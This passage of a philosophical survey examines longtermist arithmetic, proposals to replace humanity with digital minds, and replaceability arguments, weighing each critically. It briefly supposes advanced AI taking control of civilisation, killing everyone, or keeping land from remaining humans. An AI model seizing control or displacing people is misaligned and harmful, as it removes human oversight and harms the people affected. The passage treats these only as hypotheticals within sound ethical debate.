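|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (biological humans across the supercluster) | within 3,000 years | within 30,000 years |
| 10²⁵ (digital minds around one star) | within 3,500 years | within 35,000 years |
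| 10³⁸ (digital minds across the supercluster) | within 6,500 years | within 65,000 years |

Light from the centre of the supercluster takes about fifty million years to reach us, so filling it would take at least that long. Over such a period, a constant discount rate would have to be close to zero for Bostrom's conclusion to survive. He notes that a utilitarian might have to compromise on discounting, because if our actions could affect infinitely many people, an undiscounted total may be infinite whatever we do.

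Discounting gives much less protection against a rapid build-up of minds in our own solar system. Suppose 10²⁵ digital minds could live around the Sun a thousand years from now. Discounted at one per cent a year, they would still count for almost 5 × 10²⁰ present lives, so raising their chance of existing by one in fifty billion would outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. Greaves and MacAskill may therefore concede too much, because a discount rate that removes distant galaxies from the calculation can still leave the minds around a single star.

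### Does a dangerous world have a long future?

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the arithmetic without rejecting the total view or expected value. In *High risk, low reward*, he criticises the combination of two popular beliefs: that humanity faces a high risk of catastrophe, perhaps 20 per cent a century, and that lowering the risk is astronomically valuable. He argues that if the danger lasts, the first belief undermines the second, because a species that keeps running such risks will not survive for billions of years.

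His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*:

> expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries like ours if the risk is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if it is one in a thousand. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the expected value from v(1 − r) ÷ r to v ÷ r, a gain of v. So making this century safe is worth at most one extra century, because our descendants would still face the same danger.

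This greatly changes the trade-off against people now alive. If each century contains ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, our chance of surviving this century would have to rise by about 17 percentage points to outweigh 8.3 billion lives, rather than by one in 120 trillion.

However, the model is sensitive to growth, and Thorstad also works out what happens if later centuries are better than earlier ones. If value grows quadratically, for instance, the tenth century from now would be worth a hundred times as much as this one. The figures below show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

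| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| Linearly | 0.5 | 50 |
| Quadratically | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Cubically | 60.5 | 75 million |

We would expect cubic growth if settlers moved outwards in all directions at a steady speed, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Even at a risk of 20 per cent, raising our chance of surviving this century by about 0.03 percentage points would then outweigh the lives of everyone now alive. Thorstad urges caution about this model, because demographers expect the human population to shrink eventually and the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference.

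The better-known reply is that we live in a "time of perils" that will end if we survive it. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing the risk astronomically valuable again, but only if the danger is brief and the world is extremely safe afterwards. Someone who faces a 20 per cent risk of dying on each day of this weekend should do a great deal to survive it. But if the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten thousand a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, but it is worth only about a tenth of a century if the perils last fifty centuries.

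Thorstad doubts that settling other planets would end the perils soon. Settlement would protect us from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts the total existential risk this century at one in six and all natural risks together at one in ten thousand. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection against either. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the danger by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage it. This omission is important here because people who want digital minds to fill the universe often expect AI to end the danger in a similar way.

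Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that those lives are spread over a billion years, so a tiny cut in the total risk can require an enormous cut in the risk for every century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to reduce its risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

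He also shows that preventing one danger looks far cheaper when an estimate ignores the others. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures draw on work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, adding a year of life costs $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people who escape the pandemic may soon die of something else.

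These corrections seem right for anyone confident that the danger will last, but few people should be that confident. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that the danger ends after two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth about 160 centuries. So a long future can still dominate the calculation, but through a scenario that the person calculating thinks is 99 per cent likely to be false.

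### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Greaves and MacAskill regard this kind of dependence as one of the most likely ways their argument could fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it always favours such gambles once the prize is large enough.

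A better rule is hard to find. Most people would give up saving the thousand lives for certain in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten times as many. After about 2,750 such swaps, each cutting the chance by one per cent and making the prize ten times as large, the chance is down to one in a trillion and the prize is unimaginably large. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving the thousand. To avoid fanaticism, we have to refuse some swap, however much the prize grows and however slightly the chance falls, or else deny that "better than" carries over from one swap to the next. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showing that refusing has other odd results, including extreme aversion to risk. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat strong longtermism, but they admit that research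 on alternatives has barely begun.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that society's choices involve chances we already take seriously. People wear helmets to reduce a one in a million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. Greaves and MacAskill think a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. An individual who gave $10,000 of that billion would have only a one in ten billion chance of averting it, so they accept that the worry about acting on tiny chances is more serious for individuals.

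Rejecting fanaticism by ignoring chances below one in a million would save everyone on Earth from the shield. But it would not protect them from a project with a one in 100,000 chance of securing 10²⁴ lives, because that chance is above the cutoff and is worth 10¹⁹ lives in expectation, more than a billion times the present population.

An upper limit on value would protect present lives from both. If no future could be worth more than a thousand times as much as everyone now alive, only a change of more than 0.1 percentage points in the probability of such a future could outweigh us. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it can also shrink the weight of present lives. If distant galaxies already contain so many happy aliens that total value is close to the limit, saving a thousand people here would add almost nothing, even though we could never meet the aliens or affect them.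 A limit on the difference humanity can make avoids this, but has the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse raised. Bostrom replies to views of this kind that the limit must cover nearly everything of value, because if one significant part of what is good keeps adding up, a large enough future will still dominate.

### Would the fastest settlers be the happy ones?

All these totals assume that whoever settles the universe will fill it with good lives, but competition might favour civilisations that would not. Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. If the Locusts always won, the future would contain very little of value, and it would make no sense to give up anything for it.

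Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They can send out the same self-copying probes and turn to producing happiness only after the frontier has moved on. The probes would need extra instructions for this, but they already have to carry a huge store of technical and astronomical data, so the instructions might slow them by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. Even this lag would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions from changing along the way.

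The argument shows that caring about welfare need not slow anyone down, but not that the winners will care about it. The Eudaimonians also have to defend the systems they settle and remain willing to put off what they value for billions of years.

### Timing for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of speed from the opposite starting point, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He asks when they should want AI that far surpasses human abilities. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

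The scale discount also applies within a single life. Forty years is about 3 per cent of 1,400, so a person's ordinary remaining years count for little beside her possible future. With time discounting, if people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the threshold falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, and he includes models in which extra years are worth less to someone who already has many.

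Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety research, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this standpoint is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal standpoint too, but according to the forum version that work "might never get done".

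Surprisingly, the 2003 paper's calculation, which makes present lives look negligible, is the more cautious one. It justifies waiting millions of years for a small gain in safety, while the calculation that counts only present lives can justify a gamble that would probably end them all. But this caution protects us only from disasters that would also ruin the long-term future. If AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy minds, the 2003 calculation would show almost no loss.

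## Do better beings who do not yet exist have a claim to take our place?

Both discounts involve weighing living people against beings who may never exist. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in the journal *Bioethics* that we have a moral reason to let our own species die out, because such beings could have good lives. His argument doesn't depend on distant galaxies or tiny probabilities, because it concerns only how to use the Earth's land, energy and raw materials.

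### From sparing the future to improving it

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they could fall in love, write novels and feel exquisite joy. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our flaws. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so we age, crave things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. He thinks an intelligent being need not do any of this. That is a lot to assume, since designers would have to know how to give a mind the character they wanted.

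The moral part of the argument starts from a principle most people accept, that we should not improve our own lives when doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Shiller's example is ruining the climate for economic gain. He then defends a counterpart he calls the Future Beneficence Principle: we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Both principles apply even if our choice changes who will exist.

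We would need to find an important difference between the duty not to harm and the duty to benefit in order to accept the first and reject the second. One candidate is the distinction between doing harm and merely allowing it. Shiller doubts this distinction matters in itself. He suspects it seems to matter because people who do harm often intend it, and intentions play no part in either principle.

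Another candidate is the difference between lowering wellbeing and failing to raise it. Lowering a person's wellbeing means making her worse off than she would have been. But a policy that shapes the distant future also changes who will live in it, so it usually leaves no one there worse off than they would have been. A ban on lowering future wellbeing can then only mean that we must not choose a future with less wellbeing over one with more, which is the same as requiring us to choose the one with more.

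Someone might answer that history has a default course, and that we must not make the future worse than it would be on that course but needn't make it better. Shiller replies in a footnote that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, there may be no such course to compare it with. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the long run. A new railway, for example, might improve millions of future lives but also lead to a few fatal accidents, and we could never build it if only the harms counted.

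Shiller draws a parallel with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as which embryo to implant. Shiller extends the idea to artificial children, and considers it morally irrelevant that they would be made of silicon. He doesn't rely on this principle alone, because he thinks our reason to replace ourselves comes from every later generation as well as the next one. If we could create a perpetual utopia, the benefits would keep accumulating, so the scale discount is relevant to his argument too.

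He concludes that once we know how to build artificial beings who would live much better than we do and get more out of the same land and energy, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

### How humanity would end

Because Shiller rules out force and suicide, humanity would have to die out through its choices about children. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 8.3 billion people would die out in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial children.

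He also leaves open how strong the moral claim is. He allows that we might do nothing wrong by carrying on, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have whatever kind of children they like. He says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

These limits make the thesis much milder than its name suggests, but they also make extinction unlikely. Suppose nine people in ten decided to have no biological children, and the rest had two children per couple. The population would fall to 830 million and stay there. Humanity would die out only if nearly everyone agreed to the plan, generation after generation, and under Shiller's thesis nobody has the right to insist on it.

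### Three objections that Shiller answers

Perhaps our imperfections make our lives better, because overcoming obstacles is valuable. Shiller grants that a life in which we got whatever we wanted might be meaningless. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had just the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to manage money badly so that their eventual financial security will mean more to them. If some limitations are good, designers of new beings could include those and leave out the rest. They could even make creatures that die, gamble, or search for love and mostly fail to find it.

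A more practical objection is that we could perfect ourselves through medicine and genetics. Shiller replies that it would probably be easier to start afresh, since our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and our characters depend on complex interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food, land and living space. His argument here depends on Yield, because if improved humans could live as well as artificial beings, the only reason to prefer the artificial ones would be that they used fewer resources. Nobody yet knows how much power a digital mind would need.

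The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that we would lose something valuable if we filled the Earth with identical creatures. But artificial beings could differ from one another much more than humans do, and we have already greatly damaged natural diversity. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied, and he says we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

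The last two replies are hard to reconcile. If it is unfair to create worse-off people for the sake of diversity, it is also unfair to keep a few villages of them for that purpose. If the villages are not unfair, because the villagers would have good lives and would otherwise never have lived, then a larger human population is not unfair either. Allowing the villages also changes the conclusion, because the thesis no longer requires human extinction.

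### Clearing the ecosystems too

In a footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis that he finds about as plausible: we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources to create and sustain artificial creatures. He argues that nature cannot sustain itself without an immense amount of animal suffering. He writes that wild animals lead "desperate and uncertain lives", and he thinks replacing them with beings who lived as well as possible would probably be an improvement.

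A frog can lay thousands of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of each pair's offspring survive to breed. Most of the others starve, fall ill or are eaten. If those that can feel have lives with more pain than pleasure, the world would be better without them even if nobody used the pond afterwards. That argument is about suffering rather than efficiency. If wild animals mostly have good lives, the case for clearing the pond depends on whether artificial beings would get more from the same sunlight and soil. Shiller combines these two arguments, but they require opposite evidence about wild animals' lives.

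The safeguards that make his main thesis gentle do not carry over to animals. People can choose to have fewer children, but somebody would have to sterilise or kill the animals. The dwindling human population would also depend for centuries on soils and pollinating insects, unless it got its food from factories. Shiller acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether we have any duty to intervene in nature. In his reply about diversity, he suggests that an artificial population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to its natural state. He offers this only as an improvement on our present course, but it would preserve the suffering that the proposal in his footnote is meant to end.

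### The exits he offers

Shiller accepts that readers may find his conclusion so unacceptable that they take it as proof that an assumption is false. He suggests three places where they might disagree. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. He calls this very reasonable, but points out that it doesn't answer the moral question, and that a better understanding of minds might force us to face it.

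They could also hold that something about us is irreplaceable, such as our naturalness, which no designed creature could have. But he thinks it is ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Or they could claim that we owe little to future generations, which he dismisses as "an extreme view that has found few adherents".

He makes this last way of rejecting the argument seem harder to accept than it is. Someone can believe that we owe a great deal to whoever will live after us and still deny that we have any duty to bring them into existence. Parents owe their daughter food and affection, but it doesn't follow that they owed it to her to conceive her. This more moderate view faces a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

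### The non-identity problem

Suppose the present generation can either conserve the environment or exploit it. The two policies would lead people to live in different places, meet different partners and conceive at different times, so that after a few generations they would have produced entirely different populations. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, gives figures for the wellbeing of each group:

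| | People now alive | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | never exists | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | never exists |

Exploiting makes the people now alive better off. It isn't worse for group A, whose lives are mediocre but worth living, because they would never have existed otherwise. It isn't worse for group B either, because if we exploit, group B will never exist. The non-identity problem is that exploiting therefore benefits some people and harms nobody, yet most of us think it would be wrong.

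The obvious solution is that a future in which people have a wellbeing of 100 is better than one in which different people have a wellbeing of 50. Shiller's argument has the same structure, but compares human descendants at 100 with artificial beings at 1,000. If the present generation should give up 10 units of wellbeing so that people at 100 will exist instead of people at 50, it is hard to see why it shouldn't do the same so that artificial beings at 1,000 will exist instead of humans at 100.

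But the comparison supports only part of his thesis. Groups A and B can be the same size, so the case gives us a reason to care how good future lives are, but not how many there are. Much of the efficiency discount comes from the claim that the same resources could support more lives, and the duty to conserve doesn't support that part of the discount.

### Making people happy

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, would reject Shiller's argument without comparing the value of lives. He held that our acts matter morally only in how they affect people, and that where they affect nobody, "we can do as we like". Unborn people, he wrote, are not a special kind of people. Nobody is waiting to exist, so if we never build the happier beings, no one misses out. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, contrasted this person-affecting approach with the impersonal principle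 that we ought to increase happiness.

If Narveson is right, the wellbeing of possible artificial creatures gives us no reason to create them. But a strict person-affecting view also gives us no reason to conserve resources. It gives us grounds to object to pollution that will make today's children ill, and perhaps to pollution so severe that later people's lives would not be worth living. But we could not object on those grounds to a policy that leaves people three centuries from now with lives half as good as others could have had in their place.

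Hong shows that a strict view also makes most futures impossible to rank. If adding a happy artificial being, whom he calls Super Siri, left the world exactly as good as before, then a world in which she was even happier would be better, since it would be better for her. It would also be better than the world without her, although nobody in that world would have gained anything. To avoid this result, defenders of the view have to say that worlds with different populations are neither better nor worse than one another, nor equally good.

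That is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend humanity with this view. If a future with only artificial beings isn't better than one with humans in it, it isn't worse either. Narveson later wrote that people should generally have children or not as it suits them. If it suited everybody to have artificial children, or none, he would have no objection on behalf of the humans who never lived. And once artificial beings existed, their interests would count, while those of unborn humans would not.

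A weaker person-affecting view treats effects on particular people as one important consideration among several. Someone who holds it can say that we should conserve resources for our distant descendants, because total or average wellbeing also matters. But Hong points out that concern for total or average wellbeing could also favour replacing us. The more weight we give it to protect our descendants, the stronger Shiller's case for replacing us becomes.

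### Misery counts, happiness doesn't

If a couple know any child they conceive will live in constant agony, they have a strong reason not to conceive one. But most people don't think a couple who could have a happy child are under any moral pressure to do so. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* calls this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry and credits Narveson with formulating it first. Here, a "happy" life is one worth living, and a "miserable" life is one that isn't.

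The asymmetry would defeat Shiller's argument, because it implies that we have no reason to create happy beings, however happy they would be. But it is hard to justify. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because it causes real misery for an actual person. This explains why the misery counts, but creating a happy person also causes real happiness for an actual person, and we still need to know why that doesn't count in the same way.

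Relying on the asymmetry to defend humanity would also be dangerous. Suppose that of the next million human children, a thousand will have lives not worth living. According to the asymmetry, those thousand lives are a reason against having the children, and the other 999,000 are no reason in favour. We would then seem to have a duty to die out without leaving any successors. Shiller makes the same point in his remark about policies with mixed effects. The asymmetry also does not answer the part of his ecosystem argument that concerns suffering, since miserable frogs would count against the pond and contented ones would not count for it.

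Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid this by distinguishing reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a possible life can require us not to create that life. The happiness in it can permit us to create it despite the suffering, but can never require us to. So people may have children who will probably be happy, and they do nothing wrong if they have none, which seems right. But if we can have either human children or artificial ones who would suffer less, Pummer's view gives us a requiring reason to avoid the extra suffering, and that reason supports choosing the artificial ones.

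In another paper, *Adding Happy People*, Pummer rejects the asymmetry altogether. He argues that no attempt to defend it has succeeded, and that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Anyone who agrees gives up the most direct way of resisting Shiller's argument.

### Frick's conditional reasons

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) tries both to keep the asymmetry and to solve the non-identity problem. He thinks philosophers have failed to do both because they treat wellbeing as something to promote, so that we always have a reason to produce more of it. On his view, our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence.

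He had already drawn a parallel with promises in his dissertation, *'Making people happy, not making happy people'*. We have a reason to keep a promise we have made, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to ensure that *if* we create someone, that person has a good life. If a child would be miserable, we can comply only by not having the child, but if the child would be happy, we comply whether or not we have the child. This reason therefore explains both halves of the asymmetry.

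The parallel also applies to the choice between conserving and exploiting. A builder who is going to promise a customer either a roof or a garden wall, but could finish only the wall, should promise the wall. Likewise, a generation that is going to have descendants should choose the policy under which they will live well.

Philosophers had compared procreation to promising before Frick. *Problems of Population Theory* discusses Gregory Kavka's argument that we should not add people if this would leave us unable to do as well by those who already exist, just as someone who can keep only one promise should not make two. But Kavka also thought it valuable to create extra happy people, and nobody thinks it valuable to make extra promises. Frick's account avoids this difficulty because he denies that we have any such reason to create happy people.

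If Frick is right, the efficiency discount is much weaker. Suppose a field could support one human child or fifty artificial beings, each as happy as the child. We would comply with our reasons whichever we created, so the extra 49 lives would give us no reason to prefer the artificial beings. We would also have no reason to fill a barren planet.

But Shiller can still appeal to the quality of each life. If we are going to create either the child or one artificial being who would be ten times as happy, the reason that favours conserving seems to favour the artificial being. Savulescu's principle has the same condition. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, stresses that it applies only to people who are going to have children anyway, but he thinks humanity as a whole meets that condition because most people intend humanity to have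 descendants of some kind.

The best answer to Shiller here is that most people do not plan to create descendants of just any kind. A woman who wants a baby with her husband has not decided to create some being or other. She can accept that it would be better to delay pregnancy by a month if this gave her a healthier baby, and still deny that an artificial being is one of her options. But to be convincing, this answer needs an explanation of why her description of her plan should limit which beings we compare. Otherwise, people could escape the duty to conserve by describing their plans narrowly enough.

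*Against Conditional Beneficence* also criticises Frick's account, arguing that he uses the term "state-regarding reasons" for two different ideas. This part of his argument does seem to have a gap, because we might give people happiness entirely for their own sakes, and not to raise some total, while also thinking that the happiness they would enjoy is a reason to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, have reservations about the account as a whole but find it more plausible than its predecessors. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a rival explanation of both puzzles.

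### Could humanity count as a group?

Hong looks for a theory on which replacing us would make things worse even if wellbeing is the only thing of value. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing. Replacing the human would then raise total and average wellbeing. It would also be an improvement according to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. A prioritarian gives less weight to wellbeing above the human level, but ten beings who are each at least as happy as the human still have more weighted wellbeing in total.

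His solution is to give priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He adds up the wellbeing within each group and then applies a function that makes further gains to a well-off group count for less. With square roots, the formula is:

> value = √(total wellbeing of humans) + √(total wellbeing of super-beneficiaries)

If super-beneficiaries turn resources into wellbeing a thousand times as efficiently as we do, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of the resources when value is calculated with square roots, and half when it is calculated with logarithms.

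Unlike a strict person-affecting view, this theory can imply that the exploitation of the environment and the comfortable extinction of humanity are both bad, since each reduces the wellbeing of the human group. But with square roots, the ideal division is only 0.05 per cent better than giving the super-beneficiaries everything, so even a minor inconvenience in keeping humans around could make extinction the better outcome. With logarithms, the objection to extinction becomes too strong. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so losing either group would be infinitely bad, and no benefit to anyone could justify it.

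The results also depend on what counts as a group. Hong suggests grouping beings by features that explain large differences in wellbeing, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. If every individual formed a group, however, the theory would become ordinary prioritarianism and favour replacement again. Hong also concedes that his theory can favour adding one member with an okay life to a tiny royal family over doubling the wellbeing of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. He openly accepts some odd results for the sake of human survival, but those who don't already share his conclusion have little reason to accept them.

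### Replies to Shiller

Few philosophers have answered Shiller directly. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, has listed only one work that cites his. In that work, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns argues that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which depends on what we value about humans. Artificial beings could preserve what matters if we value reasoning and kindness, but not if we value the particular people and ways of life that now exist. This gives Shiller's second exit more substance than his example of naturalness does.

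Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short blog post, objects that humans have been doing what Shiller describes all along, since language and writing made us more artificial and improved our lives. But a girl who learns to write enjoys the benefit herself, whereas Shiller proposes that somebody else should have the better life. Examples of people improving themselves don't show that this kind of replacement is already happening.

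*Eigenism* (2026) confronts what it calls the "temptation of replacement" by cheaper digital minds. It warns that replacement need not involve violence, because people might stand by while economic forces eroded their influence. It proposes that new minds come to matter to us by becoming part of our social fabric, not through their numbers. This is plausible as an account of friendship or citizenship, but much less plausible as an account of whose wellbeing counts, because a lonely mind in terrible pain would have a claim to our help before it had any social ties.

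Rueda raises three problems for a similar duty, to create a happier species through genetic enhancement, though he does not discuss Shiller. Many people would refuse to take part, which could leave two species in conflict. Present generations would make sacrifices for a benefit that might never arrive, for instance if an asteroid struck halfway through. And we don't know whether our successors would value the lives we had designed for them. Rueda concludes that humanity has no duty to make way.

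The slow version of Shiller's plan partly addresses the worry about uncertainty. If the population halved each generation, about eight million people would be left after ten generations, and they could reverse course if the artificial beings turned out badly. The plan does less to address the worry about values. By then the artificial beings might be far more powerful than the remaining humans, and might not agree to give the land back.

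Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose a form of succession in which nobody would have to make way. According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their work, they regard artificial successors as insurance in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wipes us out. On the total view this is an attractive precaution, since the successors would use resources that no humans would be left to use. On a strict person-affecting view, the successors' happiness would give us no reason to create them, although people alive today might find comfort in leaving something behind.

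According to the commentary, such successors would probably not be worth much if they felt nothing. It raises the question of how many of us would choose to live extra years like a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant at chess or the piano without ever being aware of it. It also argues that the effort might do more good if we put it into preventing our extinction instead.

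## Why not kill people if the total would rise?

Killing everyone painlessly would be much quicker than Shiller's voluntary extinction and wouldn't need anybody's agreement. Shiller rules out force, but the total view does not. On that view, killing a happy person is bad because it prevents good experiences, so a killer who ensures that even more good experiences follow has more than made up for the loss.

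### Replacing a pig

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended meat-eating by arguing that nobody gains more from the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. The philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that a farmer who kills a happy pig makes up for the loss by raising another that is at least as happy. Singer thinks anyone who holds the total view must accept this in principle. On this view, animals are like vessels for something valuable, and breaking one does no harm if its contents go into another. Singer warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure can't exist outside a conscious being.

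The argument also justifies much more than eating bacon. If it is good to create happy beings, it is presumably good to create as many as the planet can hold, and small animals need less food than people do. Singer points out that we should then eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals. The efficiency discount applies the same reasoning to digital minds.

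He also imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn as a future organ donor. Engineers alter the clones so that they never develop beyond infancy, and carers keep them happy until surgeons painlessly kill them. The organ sales pay for new clones. Anyone who defends eating bacon by saying the pig would otherwise never have lived has to defend the clone farm too, or explain why being human makes the difference.

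### Why Singer exempts people

Singer wrote this as a preference utilitarian, who aims to satisfy preferences rather than produce pleasure. A being with no idea of its own future can't want to go on living, so a painless death thwarts none of its preferences. But a woman who wants to finish her studies loses something that the birth of another person doesn't restore. Singer concludes that merely conscious beings may be replaceable and that self-aware ones are not. The line between them is hard to draw, because even a chicken crossing the road wants something it must stay alive to get, as one philosopher observed in commenting on his text.

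The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had challenged this exemption. If other people's existing preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to replace that desire also outweigh it? Digital minds make the question pressing because engineers could create a trillion of them with strong, easily satisfied desires.

Singer replies that creating a preference and then satisfying it is in itself neither good nor bad. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compares a new preference to a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels. On this account, creating a trillion contented digital minds would not make up for the loss to the person who died to make room for them.

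But nobody satisfies every preference, so every life would have negative value overall, and it would be better if none of us had been born. Singer avoids this by adding a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, which might include pleasure, love and knowledge. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this makes people replaceable again. If the love and pleasure in a new life can outweigh its frustrations, then the love and pleasure in enough new lives can outweigh one person's frustrated wish to go on living. Singer could protect people from replacement by insisting that no amount of love and pleasure ever outweighs a frustrated preference, but then he would again have to say that we should never have been born.

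McMahan offers another explanation of why people are hard to replace. He thinks the strength of our interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely our present minds are connected to the minds we will have then. People usually have strong interests in their own futures, and he holds that we have much stronger reason to respect such an interest than to produce the same good by creating someone new. This fits the common judgement that saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 is more important than creating someone who will live to 60, although each adds sixty years of life.

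Yet McMahan concedes that even a "much stronger" reason not to kill can be outweighed when the numbers are large. Suppose the reason not to kill one person is a billion times as strong as the reason to create one. The reason to create Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives would still be about 120,000 times as strong as the reason not to kill everyone now on Earth. McMahan rejects every form of utilitarianism, partly because of such numbers.

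### Killing everyone

Philosophers often use mass killing as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. If someone could painlessly kill every sentient being, suffering would end, so the theory seems to recommend it. R. N. Smart made this objection in 1958, and many others have repeated it. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has a similar problem. He describes two cases:

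- **Suboptimal Earth.** Someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace us with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total wellbeing would be greater, perhaps only slightly.
- **Suboptimal Paradise.** The world is already a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more wellbeing in total.

Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases. Negative utilitarianism gives no reason to kill anyone in the paradise, because nobody there suffers. Dale Jamieson described a replacement argument against utilitarianism in 1984, but Knutsson says philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while still citing the objection to negative utilitarianism.

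The two theories can also have different implications for Earth. Suppose we would have 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and our replacements would have 1,000 and 100. A traditional utilitarian would favour killing us because the balance of happiness over suffering would rise from 5 to 900, but a negative utilitarian would oppose it because suffering would rise from 5 to 100.

Knutsson thinks it is easier to excuse killing that prevents suffering than killing that creates happiness. We put down injured animals, and a police officer may shoot someone who is about to murder a bystander, but nobody thinks we may kill so that an extra happy person can be born. These examples give negative utilitarianism limited support, however, because they involve killing the sufferer or the attacker, while the theory would also require killing contented people who threaten nobody.

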